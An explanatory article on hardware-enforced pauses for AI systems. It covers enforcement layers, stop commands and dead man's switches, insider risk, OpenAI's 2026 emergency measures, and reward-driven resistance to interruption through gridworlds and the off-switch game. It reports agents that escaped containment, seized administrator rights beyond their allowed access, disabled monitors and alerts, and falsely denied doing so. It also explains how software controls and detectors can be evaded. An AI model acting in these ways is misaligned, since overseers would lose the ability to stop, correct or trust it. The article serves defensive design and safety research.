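# Hardware-enforced pause mechanisms for AI systems, and how they resist insiders and optimisation pressure

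## What is a hardware-enforced pause?

A hardware-enforced pause uses physical equipment to halt or greatly slow an AI system, and neither the system nor its software administrators can switch it off from software. Refineries and chemical plants already use similar safety systems, which halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) extends the comparison to AI, where a kill switch would rapidly interrupt a system's operation or restrict what it can do during a harmful incident.

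A pause is a reversible halt in which the model survives and the people in charge intend to let it train or run again. A shutdown is a halt with no planned resumption. The phrase "kill switch" is loose because it doesn't specify whether anyone can undo the halt. Throttling a chip slows it without stopping it, though a deep enough throttle amounts to a pause. A bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026 covers all three actions and would force developers to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" dangerous systems, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

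*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) illustrates most of these differences. It proposes a computer for holding a potentially malicious model, with six levels of isolation. At the mildest level, the model works normally under supervision. "Probation" restricts its inputs and outputs or adds logging. "Severed" cuts the model off from every outside device but leaves its processors powered so that staff can examine its memory. "Offline" powers everything down and reversibly disconnects the cables. Severed and offline are both pauses. "Decapitation" is a borderline case because it destroys the cables, but the model can run again once someone replaces them by hand. "Immolation" is not a pause, because it destroys the equipment by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse.

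A full-chip shutdown also stops every harmless job on the chip, which is a serious drawback when nobody yet knows whether the model has done anything wrong. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that throttling, which slows the model instead, gives investigators time with less disruption. In their simulations, restricting a single memory resource on a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most of a model's arithmetic) cut performance by up to 80%. Throttling helps only if the harm depends on speed or volume, so it would not stop a model that can do damage with one short message.

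### The five parts of a pause

Every pause needs a trigger (a detector's signal or a person's decision), an authority that decides, a channel that carries the decision, an enforcement point that withholds computation, data, network access or power, and a procedure for resuming.

Suppose a company uses a GPU server to run a language model as an agent that writes code and runs commands. Suppose also that the server follows the Guillotine design, which nobody has built. Some of its processor cores run only the model's code, and others run only the supervising software. The model's cores cannot access the GPUs or the network directly. They write each request to shared memory, and a supervising core inspects the request before passing it on.

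The trigger is an alarm that the detector sends to a control console when it finds something anomalous in the model's memory. Seven people share authority over the console, and three of them must agree before the machine moves to a stricter isolation level. The supervising software can also tighten the isolation by itself, but it can never loosen it. The people's decision travels to the supervising cores over dedicated wires that the model's cores cannot reach. The supervising cores, which are the enforcement point, then stop passing on requests to outside devices. These include the GPUs, so no new work reaches them. Staff then read the frozen memory. To let the model run again, five of the seven must agree, through a tamper-resistant device that holds their keys. Mickens and colleagues chose a higher threshold for release so that it is harder for a model to get out by persuading a few people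 than for its overseers to lock it in.

Actual practice is less complete. OpenAI overhauled its emergency response after its agents escaped their controls and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the new arrangement, in which an automated monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This specifies what triggers a pause and who has the authority to order it, and it sensibly favours stopping. It leaves open which systems carry the staff's command and what ultimately cuts off the computation. If the command depends on servers that the agent has already broken into, the 30-minute rule offers little protection.

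The person who decides to pause a system may not control the enforcement point. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a cloud company or network operator may own the relevant switch, in which case responders have to work out during the incident who that is and how to contact them. The parts of a pause mechanism can still come from different designers. Ma and Forzani treat detection and enforcement as separable, provided the path between them has the same protection as the enforcement point.

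### Layers, and what a control has to trust

The location of the enforcement point matters because computers are built in layers. Applications, such as the program that serves the model, are at the top. The operating system beneath them allocates memory, files and processor time. On many servers, a hypervisor below the operating system divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Next comes firmware, the low-level software stored in each device, followed by the silicon and finally the power supply. Each layer relies on the layers below to carry out its instructions, so whoever controls a lower layer can change what happens above.

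If a pause is just a setting in the serving program that makes it stop answering, someone who controls the operating system can edit the setting or start a second copy of the program without it. If the setting is in the operating system instead, someone who controls the hypervisor can restore a copy of the whole virtual machine from before the pause. The hypervisor depends on the firmware that starts the machine, and altered firmware can load an altered hypervisor. Firmware runs on circuits, and on chips that check firmware before loading it, the circuits decide which version runs.

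A pause mechanism built into a chip still depends on the chip's power supply. An attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at the right instant can make a circuit skip a security check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) tries to defend against this attack, among others. Cutting all power to a data centre stops everything in it, but disconnecting it from the grid may not be enough. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

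An AI agent complicates this because it may already operate several layers down in the system. Coding agents can run commands, start processes and modify files on the host machine. Ma and Forzani therefore want enforcement "below any layer that AI can reach", and in their design no software can address the throttling circuits.

A security control's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the control to hold. A smaller base leaves fewer places for a fatal mistake. Guillotine's includes the supervising software, the special silicon, the physical safeguards and the detector, which its designers leave as a black box even though so much depends on it. Existing products can have a larger base than their names suggest. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips protect the memory and check the code of AI workloads, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that both functions depend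 on a secure enclave in the server's central processor, an area whose code and data the machine's administrator cannot read or alter from software. A flaw in the central processor could therefore undo the GPU's protections. The standard also cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the central processor from the trusted computing base.

### Stop commands and dead man's switches

An enforcement point needs to tell genuine instructions from forgeries, which it can do by checking their digital signatures. A digital signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If an attacker changes the message, the check fails.

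A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, where an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that the chip generates for a single use. The authority signs a reply for that number, and the reply is useless afterwards. For 128-bit nonces, Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion approvals the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be only about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Some designs use a counter instead. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a circuit that a secret message can toggle, with a counter that makes the circuit ignore repeats. Without the counter, anybody who had recorded the message that stopped the chip could replay it to restart the chip.

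Switches differ in what they do when no message arrives. A system with a stop command runs until it receives a valid order to stop, so an adversary can keep it running by cutting the cable, jamming the network or putting the chip in a shielded room. A system with a dead man's switch (named after train controls that brake when the driver lets go) runs only while permission keeps arriving, so blocking the channel stops it. An expiring chip licence is one example. Petrie considers a dead man's switch necessary for chips that may be in unknown places, shielded and offline, because there is no reliable way to send them an "off" signal.

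The reversal has drawbacks. An ordinary network failure, or a saboteur with access to the cable, can now stop legitimate work. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign the permissions, the chips would shut down permanently. To deal with network failures, Petrie proposes letting each permission last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

But a long permission also delays the pause. If each permission lasts for a time *T*, and the authority decides at a random moment to withhold the next one, the system keeps running for between zero and *T*, or *T*/2 on average. That average is twelve hours for daily permissions and two days for four-day permissions. A two-day delay may be acceptable when the concern is smuggled chips, but it would be far too long to stop an agent in the middle of a break-in.

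It makes sense to combine a stop command with a heartbeat signal. Guillotine's console can order a halt directly, which is fast. The console and the supervising cores also exchange regular heartbeats, and the machine goes offline if either side misses one, so it still stops if somebody has cut the wire.

### From governable chips to the first products

Much of the current discussion goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where the rules required it, a current operating licence. Many of the required features were already on commercial chips, but manufacturers had not designed them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical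 access to the chip. The report estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build an adequate version. The module's main near-term use was export control, so the report chiefly considered attacks by smugglers or companies evading the rules.

By 2025 some designers had begun to worry about the model itself. In Guillotine, Mickens and colleagues treat a malicious AI as the attacker. In September of that year Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, gave a keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara. The talk was mainly about global-scale computing (The Next Platform, *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*), but Ho also complained that safety work in software takes secure hardware for granted. "It assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware," he said (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*).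 Ho did not claim that the plug had stopped working, but he called the models "really devious" and wanted to make sure. "It has to be built into the hardware," TechRadar quotes him as saying. He proposed real-time kill switches, constant monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and protected execution paths inside chips.

The remarks carry some weight because they come from OpenAI's hardware chief, but they are a statement of intent, without a design or a test. A month later, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design its own AI chips and systems and develop them with Broadcom, so it could follow that advice in its own hardware.

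NVIDIA, whose GPUs much of the industry depends on, has taken the opposite position on switches inside the chip. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects controls that could remotely disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent, because they would create a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". By autumn 2026, the press was calling one of NVIDIA's own products, Sentry, a kill switch. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that sits on an agent's only path to the model, and keeps working when the server's own software can no longer be trusted. Sentry is compatible with NVIDIA's objection to switches controlled by others, because it acts on an agent's access rather than on the GPU and is controlled by whoever runs the server. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds.

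As of late 2026, Sentry is the closest thing to a commercial hardware-enforced pause. Designs that would act on the AI chip itself are at earlier stages.

| Design | Enforcement point | What starts the pause | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governable chips (CNAS) | Security module on the chip | Missing permission | Proposal |
| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | Thousands of small circuits across the chip | Missing permission | Proposal |
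| Guillotine (Mickens and colleagues) | Supervising cores, then cables and power | Command or missed heartbeat | Proposal |
| Trusted-monitor kill switch (Forzani) | Circuit inside the GPU | Command | Circuit code, verified on two GPU platforms |
| Dynamic throttling (Ma and Forzani) | Memory system of the GPU | Command or on-chip detector | Simulation |
| Sentry (NVIDIA) | Separate processor on the agent's path to the model | Policy breach or detected threat | Commercial product |

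*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and rates cloud companies' power to suspend a customer's account as deployable now. The companies already use this power routinely. The survey rates off-switches embedded in chips as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Forzani's circuit code, which dates from the same month, is a small step towards one, although nobody has manufactured a chip from it.

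There is also little record from the field. In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 newspaper column, Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which a chipmaker has acknowledged remotely disabling commercial chips over an export-control violation.

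## Why can an administrator defeat a software-only control?

Suppose a company runs a language model as an agent on one of its servers and builds the pause entirely in software. A monitoring process scans the agent's activity and, when it detects signs of trouble, changes a configuration flag from "run" to "paused". The program that serves the model checks the flag before each reply. A log records every alarm and every change to the flag.

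The monitor, flag and log in a software-only control are a running program, a stored value and a file, all managed by the operating system. An administrator is a person or program with full control of the operating system and its configuration, including what runs, what each program can access and who can change each file. The administrator can therefore stop the monitor or limit what it can access, set the flag to either value, and keep entries out of the log or remove them later. None of this requires a bug, because operating systems are designed to carry out such instructions.

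Adding more software to the same machine doesn't help much, because the administrator controls that software too. This includes a second monitor that watches the first. An administrator without the secret key can't forge a digital signature on the flag, but can replace the program that checks the signature with one that doesn't.

These powers are hard to take away because administrators need them for ordinary work. They restart programs that hang, change settings, install updates and delete old logs when disks fill up. Stopping a broken monitor is the same operation as stopping a working one, so the operating system cannot distinguish repair from sabotage. In a large AI cluster, engineers do much of this work through central systems that assign jobs, install software and grant permissions on thousands of machines. Whoever administers one of those systems has power over all the machines at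 once.

Software controls can still stop people without administrator rights, who should be most of the staff. They are vulnerable to anyone who has those rights or can acquire them.

### Four kinds of insider

An insider is anyone, human or AI agent, who can do harm through access that an organisation legitimately gave them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares insiders on six characteristics, including how deliberately they act, whether an outsider directs them and how much access they have. Motive and access vary separately, so a well-meaning person may have more dangerous access than a hostile one. Access also tends to grow, because employees who change roles often keep their old permissions (known as privilege creep) and some insiders deliberately collect more.

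*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, lists a past case in which a malicious insider denied a city administrative control over parts of its own network. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be an infrastructure engineer who administers the training cluster. That engineer could keep a model running and lock out the colleagues who wanted to stop it.

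A coerced insider acts under pressure from someone else. Martin and Mercer think the most potentially harmful insiders are those that a capable outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, recruits and directs. The outsider can choose whom to approach, so the victim will probably have the access the attack needs, such as a key that signs software or the right to grant permissions to others. Background checks at hiring can't reveal that someone will threaten an employee three years later.

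Staff can also defeat a pause through carelessness, which requires less access than deliberate sabotage. A reviewer may approve a change to the monitor without reading it, or an engineer on call may dismiss a genuine alarm at the end of a long shift. Both have legitimate authority over part of the pause and no intention of defeating it.

Convenience-driven insiders knowingly bypass a control to get their work done. At an AI company, the most likely example is a researcher who can edit the code and settings of their own experiments. Monitoring gives that researcher some reason to be annoyed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing that produces a model's output) being monitored. False alarms that halt an experiment overnight would add to the temptation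 to bypass the control.

Industrial machinery gives some idea of how common this behaviour can be. In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a questionnaire survey about protective devices on metalworking machines, such as doors that stop the machine when someone opens them. It estimated that people bypassed about 37% of these devices, permanently or from time to time. The figure comes from respondents' reports rather than inspections, and it may not hold for data centres. Still, these devices were hardware, and workers who could reach them and had a job to finish bypassed them, which suggests that hardware alone may not solve the problem.

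### The change to Grok's instructions

A case from May 2025 shows that an insider can get past a review process at an AI company. Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

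xAI already had a code review process for changes to the prompt, and it acknowledged that the person had circumvented it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

The statement didn't name the person or give a motive, so the change could have come from several kinds of insider. It does show that at least one person could change the live instructions without a reviewer's approval. The review requirement was a rule about how people should use access they already had. A pause flag stored in the same place, under the same rule, would have been just as easy to change.

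### When the insider is an AI agent

An AI agent that repairs code or runs experiments needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. Apollo Research treats insider risk as authorised access combined with a damaging action, whether or not anyone intended the damage, and an agent with credentials can meet both conditions. Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, outlined the problem in his 2024 book *Insider Risk and Personnel Security*. In a January 2025 commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, he and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, reached the same conclusion as Apollo by replacing "person" with "entity" in their definition of an insider.

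Apollo Research points out that most US insider-risk policies still refer to "a person" or "personnel", although AI models now operate on the military's classified networks.

In October 2026, an OpenAI agent switched off the automatic alerts to an OpenAI team, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, which relays a Financial Times report. A few days later, an agent working on another task removed a monitoring system and told staff it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but interpreted standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. This looks a lot like the convenience-driven employee's behaviour, except that the second agent also gave staff a false report.

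An agent can also gain administrator control that nobody intended to give it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training exercise in which an agent was meant to have access only to a test website. Its task was to make a post there show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time.

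Apollo Research overstates the similarity when it calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by humans, because several differences affect which controls will work. Human insiders can lose their jobs or go to prison, and much of the value of a log or a review comes from their fear of getting caught. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the equivalent sanction for an AI system, but they aim their proposed deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate it. Nobody knows how to make an AI agent reliably fear an audit, so a log protects against one mainly if somebody reads it in time to intervene.

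Two agents running the same model may share a blind spot or respond to the same malicious instruction, so they may check each other's work less reliably than two employees with separate histories and interests. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, which should reduce this problem, though models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes. The problem is becoming more pressing because OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If so, some of the administrators a pause must withstand will be AI agents.

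An AI system may be able to go on doing harm after an organisation removes it, as a former employee can. Martin and Mercer doubted this in 2025, but their view is now harder to defend. Apollo Research lists attempts by models to copy themselves elsewhere among the behaviours researchers have observed, and a copy on somebody else's server would survive both a pause and a decommissioning. Those observations come from research settings, and Apollo Research cautions that they don't establish how models will behave in normal use.

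Other differences favour the defender. A company can put a model through a huge number of automated tests before giving it access, which it can't do with a job applicant. Most agents also can't physically handle hardware. A person in the server room can reach a cable or a switch, whereas an agent needs a device it can control remotely or a person who will act for it. This is a good reason to put part of a pause mechanism beyond the reach of software, but an agent could still persuade someone to help it. Martin and Mercer imagine an AI system that gets wider access by telling a human systems manager that it can't do its job otherwise.

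### What the best software safeguards achieve

Companies have good software defences against an insider who acts alone. If an engineer wants to weaken the monitor on the company's server, two-person code review requires a colleague to approve the change before it enters the official code. This catches honest mistakes and makes it harder for one engineer to alter the monitor quietly. But it works only if the colleague reads carefully, and the company must still trust the repository's administrators, who can generally waive the requirement. Review also doesn't catch changes that bypass the repository.

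Signed builds close part of that gap. A build system turns the approved code into a program and signs it, and the servers run only programs with a valid signature. An engineer with ordinary access to a server can no longer substitute an altered monitor. The company still has to trust whoever administers the build system. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code during the build, so customers received it in updates that carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. If ordinary software on the server checks the signatures, the company also has to trust the server's administrator. And a signed program may still read unsigned settings, so a genuine monitor could start with its alarms switched off.

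Separation of duties gives these steps to different people, so that no one person can write, approve and install the same change. An attacker then has to recruit an accomplice, deceive a colleague or steal a second account. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes related measures that OpenAI was already using: minimal access by default, approval by several parties for sensitive resources, and tight restrictions on the systems that build and install software.

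All of these roles exist as entries in an identity system, which records who holds which permissions. Its administrator may be able to give one person two roles, or create a second "person" to approve the first one's work. Products that stop an agent by cutting off its credentials also depend on the identity system. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for an agent with ordinary permissions, but much less so for one that administers the system issuing the credentials.

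With remote logging, the server sends a copy of each log entry to a separate machine run by a different administrator. The server's administrator can't erase entries that have already arrived, which makes an insider easier to identify afterwards. However, that administrator could still make the server withhold later entries or send false ones. A sudden stop in entries can raise an alarm, but convincing false entries won't. The log machine's administrator must also be trustworthy, and logging alone doesn't block any action.

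A company that uses all four safeguards is much safer than one that relies on a flag and good behaviour, because one careless reviewer or resentful engineer should no longer be able to defeat the pause. A small group still could, namely the people who control the repository, the build system, the identity system or the servers, including through any emergency accounts that let engineers skip the usual approvals during an outage. Requiring a quorum, a minimum number of people who must agree, can limit what each of them does through official channels, but the software that counts the approvals runs on a machine whose administrator can alter it.

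### OpenAI's emergency response in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI changed its emergency response in stages, moving the power to stop a model away from the people and code closest to the work. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, the company added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can then let the model continue. OpenAI meant this option for false alarms, but it leaves the decision with the employee waiting for the result.

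After its agents broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI gave the decision to safety, security and research teams. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, so a pause could come about an hour after the first sign of trouble even if everyone follows the procedure.

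Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitors. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated test environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A replay is a fairly easy test, since the designers already knew what had happened. A harder test came in September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection was evidently quick, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed.

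The August procedure also depended on people acting as the company expected. OpenAI was still developing a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff on call didn't respond. On 2 September, the company told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). It was also reducing standing privileges (permissions that people and programs hold all the time rather than for a particular task) and adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network restrictions. Those measures address administrator power more directly than a faster alarm does.

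OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company announced in November for stopping research jobs. Each job receives an identification number. When the job requests output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Once a researcher or a monitor has ordered a stop, the engine rejects the job's further requests. The halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay arises because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the number of requests.

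OpenAI's decision to put the permission check in its inference engines is sensible. Research code changes constantly and comes from many teams, so OpenAI judged it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The engines have fewer and more uniform code paths, and a researcher or agent editing an experiment can't simply delete a check that sits there. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines deny all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to frontier-model research and would reach the remaining research within days.

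But Control Room needs a trigger, and the agents in October interfered with monitoring and alerts. A reliable way to refuse the next request doesn't help if nobody notices a problem. Even intact monitors miss many attacks. Axios reports that in tests at Anthropic, another leading AI developer, 20 of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight of the 40 every time.

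The underlying research process may also continue after a stop order cuts off its access to the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Commands the model has already issued could then still take effect. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system.

The administrators of Control Room and the inference engines still have to be trusted, because one of them could in principle alter the permission check or start an engine without it. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system, which should make such an engine harder to hide from colleagues. But this search is also a software control, so its administrator has to be trustworthy too.

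## How does optimisation pressure work against a pause?

Optimisation pressure, the push towards whatever raises a measured score, can defeat a pause even when the system isn't trying to survive and has no concept of a pause. An administrator who defeats a pause usually does so deliberately.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A pause usually cuts a task short. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), which deals with emergency stop buttons for autonomous systems, points out that the program earns less reward when a trial ends early. If the program happens to prevent a pause, for example by blocking the button, it earns more reward and the algorithm reinforces that behaviour. The algorithm only compares rewards, so this happens even if nothing in the program represents the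 button.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect with very simple learners. The agent crosses a small grid that represents a warehouse, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption freezes the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, reports that the agent scores 42 points in 8 steps by the direct route if it isn't interrupted, and 38 points in 12 steps by way of the button. A frozen agent scores about −100, so the direct route averages about −29, and taking the detour raises the average score by about 67 points.

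Of the two learning algorithms in the experiment, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. A2C's neural network had two hidden layers of 100 units and received only a numerical map of the grid, so a drive for self-preservation can't explain the result. Researchers now give the same test to language models, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts an agent as safe only if it stays indifferent to interruptions and neither disables nor avoids the switch.

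Evidence from the most capable models is not clear-cut. Ma and Forzani cite research in which frontier models tried to avoid shutdown. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that capable agents can override a containment measure in pursuit of a task, though it didn't test whether they would resist a pause.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent scores 1 for a finished task and 0 for a paused one, and the probability of a pause is 0.2. If the agent leaves the pause mechanism alone, its expected score is 0.8.

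Now suppose it can try to disable the mechanism. The attempt loses it 0.05, perhaps in time, and succeeds with probability *q*. Success removes the whole 0.2 risk of a pause, so the attempt gains it 0.2*q* on average. The attempt is worthwhile when 0.2*q* is greater than 0.05, or when *q* is above 0.25.

If the pause is a flag in a file and the agent has administrator rights, *q* may be close to 1. Enforcing the pause in hardware that software can't reach pushes *q* towards 0, so the attempt just wastes 0.05. But the agent can also change its behaviour so that the detector fires 5% of the time instead of 20%.

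| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leaves the pause alone | 0.80 |
| Tries to disable a software pause (*q* = 0.9) | 0.93 |
| Tries to disable a hardware pause (*q* = 0.01) | 0.752 |
| Behaves so that the detector fires 5% of the time | 0.95 |

Hardware protects the enforcement of a pause but leaves detection about as weak as it was. Avoiding the detector still gains 0.15, so the enforcement point receives fewer orders to act, even though it works perfectly.

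Some of that 0.15 may be welcome, because an agent can set off fewer alarms by giving up the harmful behaviour, which is what the designers want. But it can also carry on in a form that the detector misses. Both earn the same score, so training favours whichever is easier to find and takes less effort. If the harmful behaviour is also a shortcut to finishing the task, hiding it will often take less effort than giving it up. Developers can accidentally make this worse by penalising a model in training whenever the detector fires. This makes the detector part of the score, and training will then reduce alarms by either route.

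Ma and Forzani outline two ways to trigger their throttling circuits. One is an on-chip classifier, which would depend on progress in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity means. The other is a cryptographically verified signal from a trusted outside authority, which an AI or a person might intercept or block. The on-chip classifier would be much harder to switch off or alter, but it would miss any harmful behaviour it couldn't recognise.

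The larger the reward for finishing a task, the lower the *q* at which trying to disable the pause is worthwhile. If the reward in this example is 100 and an attempt still reduces reward by 0.05, trying is worthwhile at any *q* above 0.0025, or one success in 400 attempts. Hardware that is merely difficult to defeat may not be enough in that case.

Unlike a shutdown, a pause lets work resume, which can reduce the pressure to evade it. Suppose a paused task resumes later and still earns the agent 0.9, so that each pause loses it only 0.1. Disabling the mechanism then gains at most 0.02, which is less than the agent loses by making the attempt, and avoiding the detector gains just 0.015. A developer can therefore remove most of the pressure by giving full or nearly full credit for work that resumes after a pause, at least for tasks without a fixed deadline.

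### The off-switch game

One approach is to ensure that an agent gains nothing by resisting a pause. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone.

The game has a human and a robot. The robot can take an action that is worth *U* to the human, and it aims to maximise that value but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human what it plans to do and waiting for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

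A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot thinks *U* might be. A robot that doesn't ask can only choose the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

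This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could turn out either way.

Suppose the robot believes that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a robot that couldn't ask would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it can defer, the human permits the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative, which raises the expected value from 0 to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

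A robot that is certain of an action's value, *U*, gains nothing by asking a human first. If it is sure *U* is +10, it expects 10 whether it asks or not, so it has no reason to protect the switch, and any small loss from waiting gives it a reason to bypass the switch. Human error also gives it a reason to do so. If the human wrongly stops one good action in ten, the robot expects 9 from asking and 10 from acting without asking.

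An uncertain robot can tolerate much more error. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring in the first example is still worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.6, and it stays worthwhile until the error rate reaches about 43%. But if the robot is 99% sure that *U* is +10, with a 1% chance of −20, it does better to bypass any human who errs more than about 2% of the time. The danger therefore comes from combining an overconfident agent with ordinary, fallible overseers. Overriding a human isn't always wrong, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

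They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to *U*. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgement. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random. An automatic detector with many false alarms is somewhat like a random switch, so improving its accuracy would also give an agent more reason to accept pauses.

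*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people may choose badly because their preferences are inconsistent or because they can't process information fast enough, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. Staff overseeing an agent that issues commands faster than they can read them face a similar problem. The paper calls the normal distribution and the model of human error in the original Off-Switch Game paper typically unrealistic. It extends the original result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

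Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. More uncertainty than that strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The loss of usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for general-purpose agents because they have an enormous number of possible actions.

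The game also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about *U* that way, and then decide for itself. The game further assumes that the robot describes its plan honestly. An agent that could mislead the human would get approval without touching the switch, which is similar to avoiding the detector in the worked example. Today's language models aren't built around an explicit, well-calibrated estimate of what their overseers want, so the game gives designers a goal but not yet a property they can rely on.

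### Agents that learn to ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes how interruptions during training can change what a system learns. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Because these interruptions have become part of the task, outdoor work now averages about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

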